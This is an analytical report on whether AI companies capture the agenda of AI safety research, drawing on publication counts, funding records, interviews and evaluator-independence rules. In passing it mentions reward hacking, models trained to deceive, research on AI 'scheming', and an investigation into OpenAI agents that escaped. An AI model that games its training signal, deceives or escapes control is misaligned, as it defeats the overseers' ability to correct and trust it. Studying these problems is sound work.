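| Accuracy (such as hallucinations and coding errors) | 28 | 7.8 | 24 | 15.7 |
| Behaviour (such as persuasion and flattery) | 16 | 4.5 | 6 | 3.9 |
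| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 4.2 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.3 |

Without medicine and misinformation, the gap disappears, and the companies' rate is slightly higher, at about 35 papers per thousand against the universities' 32. Three of the six universities have medical schools, which may explain some of the difference in medicine. The difference in misinformation is harder to explain, since the companies' own products can produce it. On accuracy, the companies published at twice the universities' rate, even though hallucinations have already brought legal trouble. Companies also have a commercial reason to study hallucinations, because customers want accurate products.

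The table counts papers that mention certain terms, whether or not they study the risks. Strauss and colleagues found the papers by searching titles and abstracts, and only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones met the team's own definition of safety research. The others might, for instance, describe a model built for bankers. The search for behavioural risks also included "reward-hacking", a problem that usually arises before release, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it.

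The categories create a similar difficulty. The study labels alignment "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so every alignment paper counts as pre-deployment research by definition. The language model could give each paper only one label, and it put some well-known papers on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, under alignment and other headings, even though people encounter sycophancy in finished products. The team noticed the problem and included those papers in the keyword table, but the finding that companies concentrate on pre-deployment work still depends partly on where the study draws the boundary.

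Part of the decline in work on bias may also be a change of vocabulary. If companies now describe bias as a feature of a model's personality, a classifier that sorts papers by their abstracts could well put theirs under alignment. The change could still matter, because testing a model's opinions won't show whether it turns down qualified applicants from one group.

### Papers that acknowledge company money

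Company funding is another possible sign of influence, besides where authors work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines who funded the research in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, with a focus on the last five years. The funding data came from Scopus, a commercial database that records the funders named in papers' acknowledgements. One person sorted the more frequent funders by hand, and software matched the rest against the resulting list of companies. A German state ministry and the VW Foundation partly supported the project.

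The share of papers that acknowledged company money rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. About half of all the papers named only public or non-profit funders, and 40% named no funder.

The papers without a named funder probably include many of the companies' own, because scientists at Google or Meta who write up work they did on salary usually have no grant to acknowledge. If so, the study provides much more evidence about researchers who took company grants than about company laboratories. It also covers AI in general, so it can't show whether safety research follows the same pattern.

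Papers with company funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. The abstract gives a more dramatic comparison, in which 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% and 2% for the other groups. Those percentages are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The company-funded group had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of its papers had at least 570 citations each. The group with public or non-profit funding had an h-index of 893, so its papers needed at least 893 citations to count as highly cited.

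The threshold also rises as a group grows. If every paper in a group were duplicated, the papers would be just as well cited as before, but the percentage would normally fall. The group with public or non-profit funding is more than five times the size of the company-funded one, so this method puts it at a serious disadvantage, and the medians are a better way to compare the two.

Funding explains little of the variation in citations between papers. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of 0.133 and interpret it as 13.3% of the variance, but the share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%.

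The title also includes "Greater Insularity" and "Larger Recency Bias", but the results for both are weak. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. The tendency to cite within the same group was even stronger among papers with other funding and papers with no funding. Company-funded papers cited work that was on average 4.79 years old, compared with 4.92 years for papers with other funding and 5.03 for those with none, a difference of at most about three months.

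The difference in median citations is consistent with selection by funding, in which researchers whom companies favour become more prominent. But it would also appear if companies funded people who were already prominent, and the study did not compare researchers before and after a grant. A citation can also be weak evidence of influence on ideas. Gnewuch and Ruas give the example of PyTorch, a programming library that Meta created and that researchers use widely. Someone who cites the PyTorch paper has used Meta's software but hasn't necessarily adopted any of Meta's views.

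### How the balance has shifted

Worry about these numbers grew in 2023, when Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published an article in *Science*. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a notice from the institute where two of them worked, reports their main point that industry increasingly dominates the computing power, data and skilled researchers that modern AI research needs.

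Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a follow-up to the article, reports that the share of papers at ten leading AI conferences with an author from industry rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. It also reports that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021, and that their image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of academic ones. The MIT project behind this warning about industry influence had grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, as well as from the US National Science Foundation and Good Ventures, a foundation that also funds AI safety research.

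The share of papers with industry authors seems to have stopped rising since 2020. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, classified AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 2021 to 2025. Among papers whose authors' employers they could identify, 38% had at least one industry author in 2021 and 35% did in 2025. They could not identify the employers for more than a third of the 2025 papers. They checked 50 of these unknown papers by hand for each year, and if the samples are typical, the share was about 35% in 2021 and 36% in 2025. The comparison with 2020 is rough because it sets preprints against conference papers.

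Companies may still be gaining power over the field even if their share of papers is flat. Between 2021 and 2025 the number of AI preprints in the study more than tripled, and a university can add to that total without training a large model. The figures on model size are better evidence of how much academics depend on companies.

AI safety has grown much faster than AI research as a whole. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 34 safety papers at major conferences in 2020, or 0.5% of the papers accepted, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The fastest growth came between 2023 and 2024, when the count rose from 160 to 580. The 2025 total exceeds the number that Strauss and colleagues found over more than five years at the eleven institutions they studied, so their results describe the field when it was much smaller.

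According to *Whose Safety?*, most safety papers rely on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or on the inner workings of models. Few use evidence from people, deployed systems or audits. Neglect of deployment is therefore common across the field, including outside AI companies. Critics could reply that other researchers followed the companies' lead. Another possible reason is that benchmarks are cheap and researchers can run them without anyone's permission, whereas studying real users usually requires a company's cooperation. In that case, the companies would be partly responsible for the gap because they control the data, even if they didn't influence what academics wanted to study.

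### What three companies published, by approach

In an earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 technical papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank with roots in effective altruism, and wanted to help other funders avoid duplicating research that companies would do anyway.

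Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers help to train it. Another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model. Ten were about robustness, or reliable behaviour in unusual situations, and nine were about safety evaluations. The remaining eleven covered seven other approaches.

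Delaney and colleagues then asked what a company might gain from each approach, such as a better reputation, readiness for regulation or more useful products. Human feedback did very well on usefulness, because it is a large part of what turned raw language models into chatbots that people want to use. We would expect this result under agenda capture, since the most popular kind of safety research also helps companies sell their products.

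Interpretability research is harder to explain by corporate incentives. Delaney and colleagues thought that most customers would hardly notice progress on it and that any commercial benefit would be indirect. Because Anthropic had written most of the papers, they suggested that the company's values and history might explain the topic's popularity better than corporate incentives in general.

They also predicted which approaches companies would continue to neglect. One was the study of "model organisms", simple AI systems that researchers train to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the problem. Anthropic's researchers had pioneered this approach, but companies have reasons to avoid it, since evidence of deception could encourage regulation or make them look negligent after an accident. They also expected companies to do little work on multi-agent safety, the dangers of AI systems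 interacting with one another, or on designing safer alternatives to today's models. Strauss and colleagues, whose data run eight months longer, still found very little company research on the safety of AI agents.

The 2024 study also shows that such counts can miss relevant work. It lists no papers on multi-agent safety, but Google DeepMind had a team working on interactions between agents and had published a set of tests for cooperation called Melting Pot. The search missed relevant papers whose first author worked elsewhere or whose title lacked the right keywords. The first version of the report also left out some papers because of a coding error, which was later corrected.

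Delaney and colleagues did not count university papers, so they can't say whether companies favour human feedback more than academics do. Because they also excluded research on systems already in use, their results can't confirm or refute the finding that companies neglect what happens after release.

### What the counts leave out

Company scientists publish only part of what they do. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. After researchers moved permanently from a university to industry, they wrote 65% fewer papers a year and registered far more patents.

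Counts of papers therefore probably understate how much research companies do, and they may also misrepresent what that research is about. If a company published its interpretability research to attract recruits but kept its studies of users private, it would look as if it had never studied users. Outsiders would still have good reason to complain about the secrecy, but shifting academic funding away from interpretability would do nothing to fix it.

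Some safety research goes unpublished for understandable reasons, which a publication list can't distinguish. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a defence against misuse can help attackers get around it, and that researchers sometimes don't want to go to the trouble of writing a paper. They also mention commercial secrecy, since many safety techniques make models more capable.

Strauss and colleagues suspect that companies have started withholding more of their research. In their data, Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They also cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was slowing its releases to keep a competitive edge. But output also fell notably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Three universities are unlikely to have all cut back in a year when, by Maganur and Kejriwal's count, AI preprints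 grew by half. The database may have been slow to add recent papers, in which case some of DeepMind's decline may not be real either.

A publication list doesn't show why anyone chose a topic. A paper on human feedback might come from a scientist who fears a catastrophe, a manager who wants a better chatbot or a student who hopes for a job. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk, which they think spread through company laboratories before reaching universities. That order is doubtful, since Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied existential risk, opened ten years before OpenAI. Companies would publish much the same papers whether managers picked the topics or researchers who already feared advanced AI brought their interests with them.

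University research is also a poor guide to what the field would look like without companies. The more companies influenced academics, the more alike the two groups' research would become, and complete capture might leave no gap. The difference between 4% and 6% on high-stakes topics could therefore occur with very little company influence or a great deal of it.

Timing could help separate those possibilities. If companies lead, academics should take up a topic after companies do, and academics with company grants or data should take it up before other academics. None of these studies tests that. It would be hard to test with yearly counts in a field that changes this fast, because an event such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 can lead companies and universities to take up the same questions at once.

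## What fieldwork and interviews show

Publication counts can't explain why researchers chose their topics, so some scholars have studied the researchers themselves. The main study of AI safety as a community is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues. It appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*.

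An epistemic culture is the habits and institutions that people in a field use to decide what they know. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea by comparing particle physicists, who work in huge collaborations, with molecular biologists, who mostly work at their own benches. Ahmed and colleagues apply the idea to people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future. They argue that these overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge and who advise decision-makers.

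In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), Ahmed explained how the study began. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a tightly knit group of people working on AI safety at academic and industry events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving them large sums through a charity called the FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed wanted to see how the money would affect the community. The team discussed whether the study would still be worth reading if the community dissolved within a year. Bankman-Fried's company went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

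The study is qualitative. According to a talk notice from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where the team worked, the team examined four "sites": web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The team chose to describe one community in detail and did not examine neighbouring ones such as AI ethics, so the study can't show whether AI safety is more closed or more uniform than other fields.

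### Recruiting people and settling questions

Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds web forums about the future of AI, and then takes a job building language models at a technology company. In this story, the student gets friends, reading and a career plan from the community before any company is involved. Ahmed told Hendrix about meeting people wearing effective altruism merchandise who didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

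Members of the community describe the recruitment in similar terms, often with some unease. The forum post *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* reports that university clubs, retreats and workshops multiplied in 2022 and 2023. It warns that the organisers, many of whom are not experts in AI, have an incentive to recruit people without worrying much about whether the arguments are solid. *Now what?* jokes about a "pyramid scheme" in which everyone tries to double their impact by recruiting two more people, leaving nobody to do the research. Career advice also influences recruits' ambitions. *AI safety undervalues founders* complains that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, gives researchers much more attention than founders.

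On the forums, members judge an argument by commenting and voting on it, and a writer's reputation matters. To join the AI Alignment Forum, the most selective of them, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members. The forum's moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough, according to Transformer. Some members doubt that this system works. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* says there is "a rot" in the effective altruism community and blames it partly on wrong beliefs about how well forum discussion leads to the truth and how much peer review helps. Like the other complaints, it appeared on the community's own forums, so members can evidently criticise the community there.

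The AI safety community argues about numerical forecasts. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety researchers from 2023 and early 2024, included the date of human-level AI and the probability of catastrophe among its standard questions. Among the group forecasts it lists from that time, the median date was 2047 in a survey of 1,714 people, 2031 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and 2032 on another, Manifold. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap, but a newcomer who trusted the forecasting sites would have felt much more pressure to change careers quickly than one who trusted the survey.

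The community also argues about who should make its forecasts. In *casebash's Shortform*, the forum user casebash objected that three people had left a respected organisation in the field for work that would speed up AI, and urged such organisations to hire more carefully. Screening for shared values might protect a forecasting group from industry, but it would also leave the group with fewer people likely to question its assumptions.

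Prize competitions use money to attract outsiders. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead added that an entry could also win by informing a panel of "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The fund was inviting strangers to argue it out of its own beliefs, which few funders do. But it set the questions, and an essay on something it didn't already care about had little chance. The fund collapsed with its parent company, and Beckstead later wrote that it would probably never pay the prizes.

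Some of the fund's grants also went to computer science professors, who used them to buy a semester free of teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix that these professors saw the money as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the donor's ideas. When Ahmed presented the paper at Princeton, someone in the audience asked whether the community disclosed its funding, as researchers funded by tobacco money must. Ahmed answered that the team had seen forum users advise one another to play down links to effective altruism. If that habit is common, outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the field's apparent support is independent.

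### Journals, forums and the charge of insularity

Critics object most to how the AI safety community handles research papers. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told him that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

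Transformer describes some of the harms. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature. Other researchers compare work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to research fifty years ago on whether apes could learn language. They point out that most papers reporting scheming were written by a small, overlapping group of authors who already believed powerful AI was near. Such authors may read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and reviewers who share their expectations may not notice. Transformer's criticism extends to its own funding circle, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation close to effective altruism.

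Safety researchers reply that journals and conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works poorly. So many overworked reviewers have handed papers to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading conference, condemned the practice. Researchers across machine learning, not only in safety, now post papers online before review. Some people in the safety community also see advantages in small, close groups. aog argues in *aog's Shortform* that "intellectual scenes" with a shared framework can develop ideas that outsiders would find strange, and that this makes new discoveries more likely.

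The complaint about speed justifies posting early, but it doesn't explain why someone would never submit the paper for review. Many people now do submit. *Whose Safety?* found 2,182 safety papers among those accepted at ten peer-reviewed conferences between 2020 and 2025, most from the last two years. The charge that the field bypasses peer review is therefore less accurate than it was in 2022, when Ahmed and colleagues began their study. But the count doesn't show who wrote the papers. Much of the growth may come from academics who had never used the forums, while the original community publishes as it did before.

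Peer review also doesn't guarantee that anyone has repeated the work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. This is a harsh standard, because other researchers rarely have time to replicate a new result before the paper reporting it is published. A fairer check would look for replications published later and compare alignment with other parts of machine learning. Navaie also found that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations seriously.

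The other common reply to the charge of insularity is that universities lack access to leading models. Transformer reports that training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, and that only the developers have full access to the best models. It adds that access varies within companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do. But to the extent that the reply is right, it supports the weak version of the capture claim, that the field depends on the companies.

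Critics of AI safety have also had trouble with peer review. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue, told Hendrix that they had collected papers about power in AI that had been hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had said that some of the papers were too negative about the community or generalised too readily about people. The editors thought those reviewers were enforcing the norms of computer science, so they set up a "supportive" process in which contributors reviewed one another's papers. That process doesn't make the papers wrong, but safety researchers on the forums could give much the same reason for preferring reviewers who share their assumptions.

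### Which way the influence ran

Ahmed and colleagues describe a movement that had its own donors and beliefs before its members spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Like the chronology, this is evidence against the idea that companies created the field.

Émile Torres, another contributor to the special issue, spent ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, and is now one of its harshest critics. Torres told Hendrix that in most industries the profit motive explains nearly everything a company does, but that at the leading AI companies it explains half or less. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had a long history in the movement, and Torres says they started the company because of the movement's ideas about superintelligence. Google came later, hoping to make money. Torres mainly wants to discredit these ideas and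 so has a reason to stress their importance, but more sympathetic researchers agree about the origins. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

Once the companies had products to sell, they could influence the movement in return. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there had been room for research with no commercial use, but that keeping it separate from the business is probably harder now. Another former OpenAI employee, who asked not to be named, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers for anything unflattering. Researchers who expected trouble getting a paper approved wondered why they should start the project. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that claims about how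 good AI will be are held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

The account of the review process is direct testimony of agenda capture, because the reviews discouraged research before anyone had begun it. However, it comes from one person at one company and concerns only the company's own staff. The clearest allegation of influence on outsiders in Transformer's article comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Interpretability has little obvious commercial value, so if Hendrycks is right, a company's leaders spread their scientific preferences to the field without necessarily serving its business. Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work. If outside researchers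 simply follow the companies, some of them should lose interest too.

Mutual influence between the movement and the companies fits this evidence better than influence in one direction. Replacing company grants with money from the movement's donors may therefore not solve the problem, since those donors can also shape research by choosing what to fund. The two sources of money may even merge. *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* notes that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

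### Disagreement among insiders

The 17 researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* agreed with each other less than the interviewer had expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality, collapsing institutions or people gradually losing influence over events. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different.

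They also disagreed about the movement's mistakes. Some said it had helped start a race by supporting the leading AI companies. Others thought calling for a pause in AI development had been unhelpful. Several complained of insularity and too little independent thought. These complaints count against the view that industry controls the field's opinions, since some insiders regard closeness to industry as one of the field's main errors. They also suggest that members could see for themselves what Ahmed and colleagues described.

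The split over industry also appears in how members describe their own field. aog identifies two especially influential clusters. One wants to pause or stop AI development, and includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the campaign group Pause AI. The other works on technical safety for current kinds of models, and includes Anthropic and nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR. A critic who has the second cluster in mind will find the capture claim much more plausible than one who knows only the first.

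The interviews probably understate this disagreement. Many interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but none of the people the interviewer approached there were available. Everyone interviewed was also at least partly convinced that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so the interviews can't show how the field treats people who doubt that.

Even a random sample of 17 people can miss a view that some researchers hold. If one researcher in ten held it, about one such sample in six would include nobody who did. The interviewer instead looked for senior people with varied opinions who were easy to reach. Seven interviewees accepted the takeover story and two rejected it, but those counts don't show how opinion divided across the group, because topics varied between conversations and the other eight may never have discussed it in those terms.

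### What researchers say about industry

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked a wider group why so little research on AI safety and ethics involves human participants. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts people from both fields. Of those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 studied AI's interaction with society, 25 worked on governance and 10 on ethical or philosophical questions.

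Several interviewees distrusted what companies publish. A policy manager at a nonprofit said that much of the evidence comes from companies with "business incentives" to make their models look robust, and that people accept it because they assume the companies have the best scientists. The only interviewee from industry was among those worried about commercial influence on research. But the companies have data on how huge numbers of people use AI, which outsiders need for the studies they want to see. Some participants favoured closer partnerships in which companies would adopt more academic standards, though the companies would still control access to the data.

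Participants also noticed the imbalance between the two camps. One governance researcher said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another interviewee suspected that the safety community is somewhat prejudiced against universities because it believes much of the good research has come from elsewhere.

The survey suggests more ordinary reasons for the lack of research on people. Respondents rated lack of time as the biggest barrier, followed by funding and difficulty finding participants. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000. Supervisors also influence what students work on. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" socially important questions while making the work look like a conventional AI thesis, because the student's adviser cared only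 about improving test scores. The adviser was an academic computer scientist, and the student didn't mention company pressure.

Technical researchers valued studies with people only modestly less than researchers on AI and society did. By the survey's estimates, they still rated such studies as more useful than automated methods for serious harms that are already happening. Cost and training therefore seem to explain much of their preference for benchmarks in practice. This is a rival explanation for some of the gaps that Strauss and colleagues attributed to commercial incentives.

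The survey could not have detected much company influence, because none of the twelve barriers that respondents rated concerned pressure from companies or access to company data. The remarks about industry come only from the interviews, and 14 of the 17 interviewees worked or studied at universities. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that industry researchers were underrepresented relative to their influence, and that people who volunteered for an interview probably already liked research with human participants. Bo and colleagues are also academics with experience of such research. The interviews are good evidence of what university researchers suspect about companies. Company scientists are better placed to know which projects their employers discouraged, but they often need permission to talk about it.

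## What funding records and career paths show

Outsiders can study public records of grants, share sales and job changes without a company's permission. These records are a good way to test the weak version of the capture claim, that AI safety depends on AI companies. They are also relevant to the usual reply, that the field gets most of its money from other sources.

### Who pays for AI safety

The field's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (Jacobin, 2026) takes the donor's 2025 totals from a public grants database. Of roughly $840 million, nearly $490 million (58%) went to "long-term and existential risk" and about $150 million to global health and development. Davis describes the first category as overwhelmingly AI safety, so spending on AI safety alone was somewhat below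 $490 million.

Governments have become major funders too. A dataset of 323 events in the field's history, posted on LessWrong in 2026, attributes $159 million to Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million to the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million to Canada, and about $20 million each to Australia and the US National Science Foundation. The person who compiled it concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is doubtful because the dataset counts only individual grants. Those total about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. By Davis's figures, Coefficient Giving gave more than that to long-term risks in 2025 alone.

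Some organisations draw on many smaller sources. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, lists among its donors the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Security Institute, people from the trading firm Jane Street and several funds close to effective altruism. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

AI companies pay for safety research mostly by employing the people who do it, and grant records don't include this spending, which could be very large. In late 2025 a commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. At that rate, about 900 people would cost as much in a year as all of Coefficient Giving's grants for long-term risks, before counting computing power. The reply that others pay for AI safety is true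 of many independent organisations, but it may be false of the field as a whole.

### How company wealth reaches the donors

Donors to AI safety have had financial links to AI companies from early on. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, recount how Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million, about 70% of its technical AI safety spending that year, to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a leading donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round, announced in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune has supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money, also invested.

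Money is starting to flow from company shares to charities. Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at what Davis estimates was a value of around $1.5 trillion. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and staff and the company itself are also giving. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, reports that the company encourages new hires to commit some of their shares to charity. Anthropic has also announced a public benefit fund, which will commit shares to charities and "specific populations". TechCrunch, cited by Shultz, reported that the flotation could deliver $156 billion to charity.

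Anthropic matches its employees' donations to charity. According to an employee who commented on Carlsmith's post, the company adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for every dollar that later staff donate, on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in shares could therefore pledge $5 million and have the company add $15 million. Charities would receive $20 million, twice the value of the employee's shares.

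Nobody knows yet how much of this will go to AI safety. Some employees have reportedly suggested that they will give to organisations close to effective altruism, but they could also give to malaria charities or universities. Even 1% of the $156 billion would be more than three times what Coefficient Giving spent on all long-term risks in 2025. The total could shrink, because it depends on the share price and on people keeping their promises. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, once disclosed that the pledge on her shares was not legally binding.

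These gifts can influence charities without any action by Anthropic. A charity that expects a donation of shares has a reason to avoid work that might lower the share price. That reason is much weaker once the donor has sold the shares and put the money in a fund, and a donor who fears AI may be glad to pay for criticism of the company. But philanthropic funding will be harder to describe as independent of industry when the donors' wealth comes from an AI company.

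The ties are also personal. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later helped found Open Philanthropy. Shultz, citing a *New York Times* investigation, says that Dario Amodei became involved in effective altruism through GiveWell in 2008. Both Amodeis have said they don't identify as effective altruists, though Dario Amodei has expressed sympathy with much of the movement. Shultz finds their denials hard to believe. If Shultz is right, the link is at least as much evidence that the movement influenced the company as the reverse.

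### The evaluators' ties

Bak-Coleman maps such ties for the organisations that want to check AI companies from outside. The map covers the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The nonprofit Transluce says on its *Governance* page that it founded and chairs the forum. Bak-Coleman finds a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to create evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. There are a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, an older civil liberties group.

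Page Hedley, for example, runs Guidelight, a forum member. Hedley has advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at a Georgetown University centre that effective altruists fund, directed the AI programme at the effective altruist charity Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded a forecasting institute with similar funding. Rajiv Dattani is another example. He sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer, and was a founding adviser at Transluce.

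Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, the charity was "Carboniferous Giving" and the evaluator was "Cleaner Futures". The comparison is effective because most people would be suspicious without knowing anything about the individuals, but it leaves out an important difference. Many of the donors and staff on the AI map have said for years that AI could kill everyone, while people rarely join oil companies because they fear the product.

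A career path also doesn't show what someone learned from each job. After leaving OpenAI, Hedley helped to organise a public campaign in 2025 against its plan to end nonprofit control. A former employee who still admires the company looks the same on a map of career paths as one who left to oppose it. Bak-Coleman anticipates such replies, including the point that some people have sold their shares or put them in charitable vehicles, but is concerned with the whole arrangement, whatever the individuals intend.

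*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that people in the White House and some AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. METR looked into the case of OpenAI's escaped agents, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials answer more generally that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that former company staff are well qualified to test models. Both points may be true, but neither removes the conflict of interest, and a small field will have many such conflicts even if its members are honest.

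### The rules for independence

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. The forum says that companies should not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that payment must never depend on the findings. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce potential conflicts of interest, and have funding that will continue if they embarrass a company.

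More than 200 people have signed the letter, including prominent critics of the industry such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the conditions as something the industry's friends wrote for themselves. But the letter sets no limit on donors who own shares in AI companies, the tie that most worries Bak-Coleman. It also allows companies to pay evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on what they find.

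METR's funding rules are stricter. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free tokens for using the companies' models in evaluations, research and engineering. The reasonable-outsider test that Bak-Coleman used against the forum comes from METR's conflict-of-interest policy.

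The flotation could test the ban on gifts made by employees or at their direction. An Anthropic employee might give to a pooled fund whose managers then decide on their own to fund METR. The ban would not obviously cover that money. METR already lists Longview's pooled funds among its supporters.

In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, elizabethbarnes explains that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff, because judging the companies' safety arguments requires people who might otherwise work for them. An evaluator that stays independent by refusing company money therefore has to spend much of its philanthropic funding on matching the companies' pay.

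Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence as holding no equity in the company being evaluated and not depending on it financially or operationally. The post announces that a METR team has begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working as evaluators. A consultancy that helps other firms adopt AI might struggle to meet the forum's condition about other significant business.

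### Gaps in the forum's standard

People involved in the forum responded to Bak-Coleman's map by pointing to its detailed standard, AEF-1, from December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found several gaps in the standard. One question on its checklist is whether evaluators "simultaneously work for" the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually consider a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, considers competing interests relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

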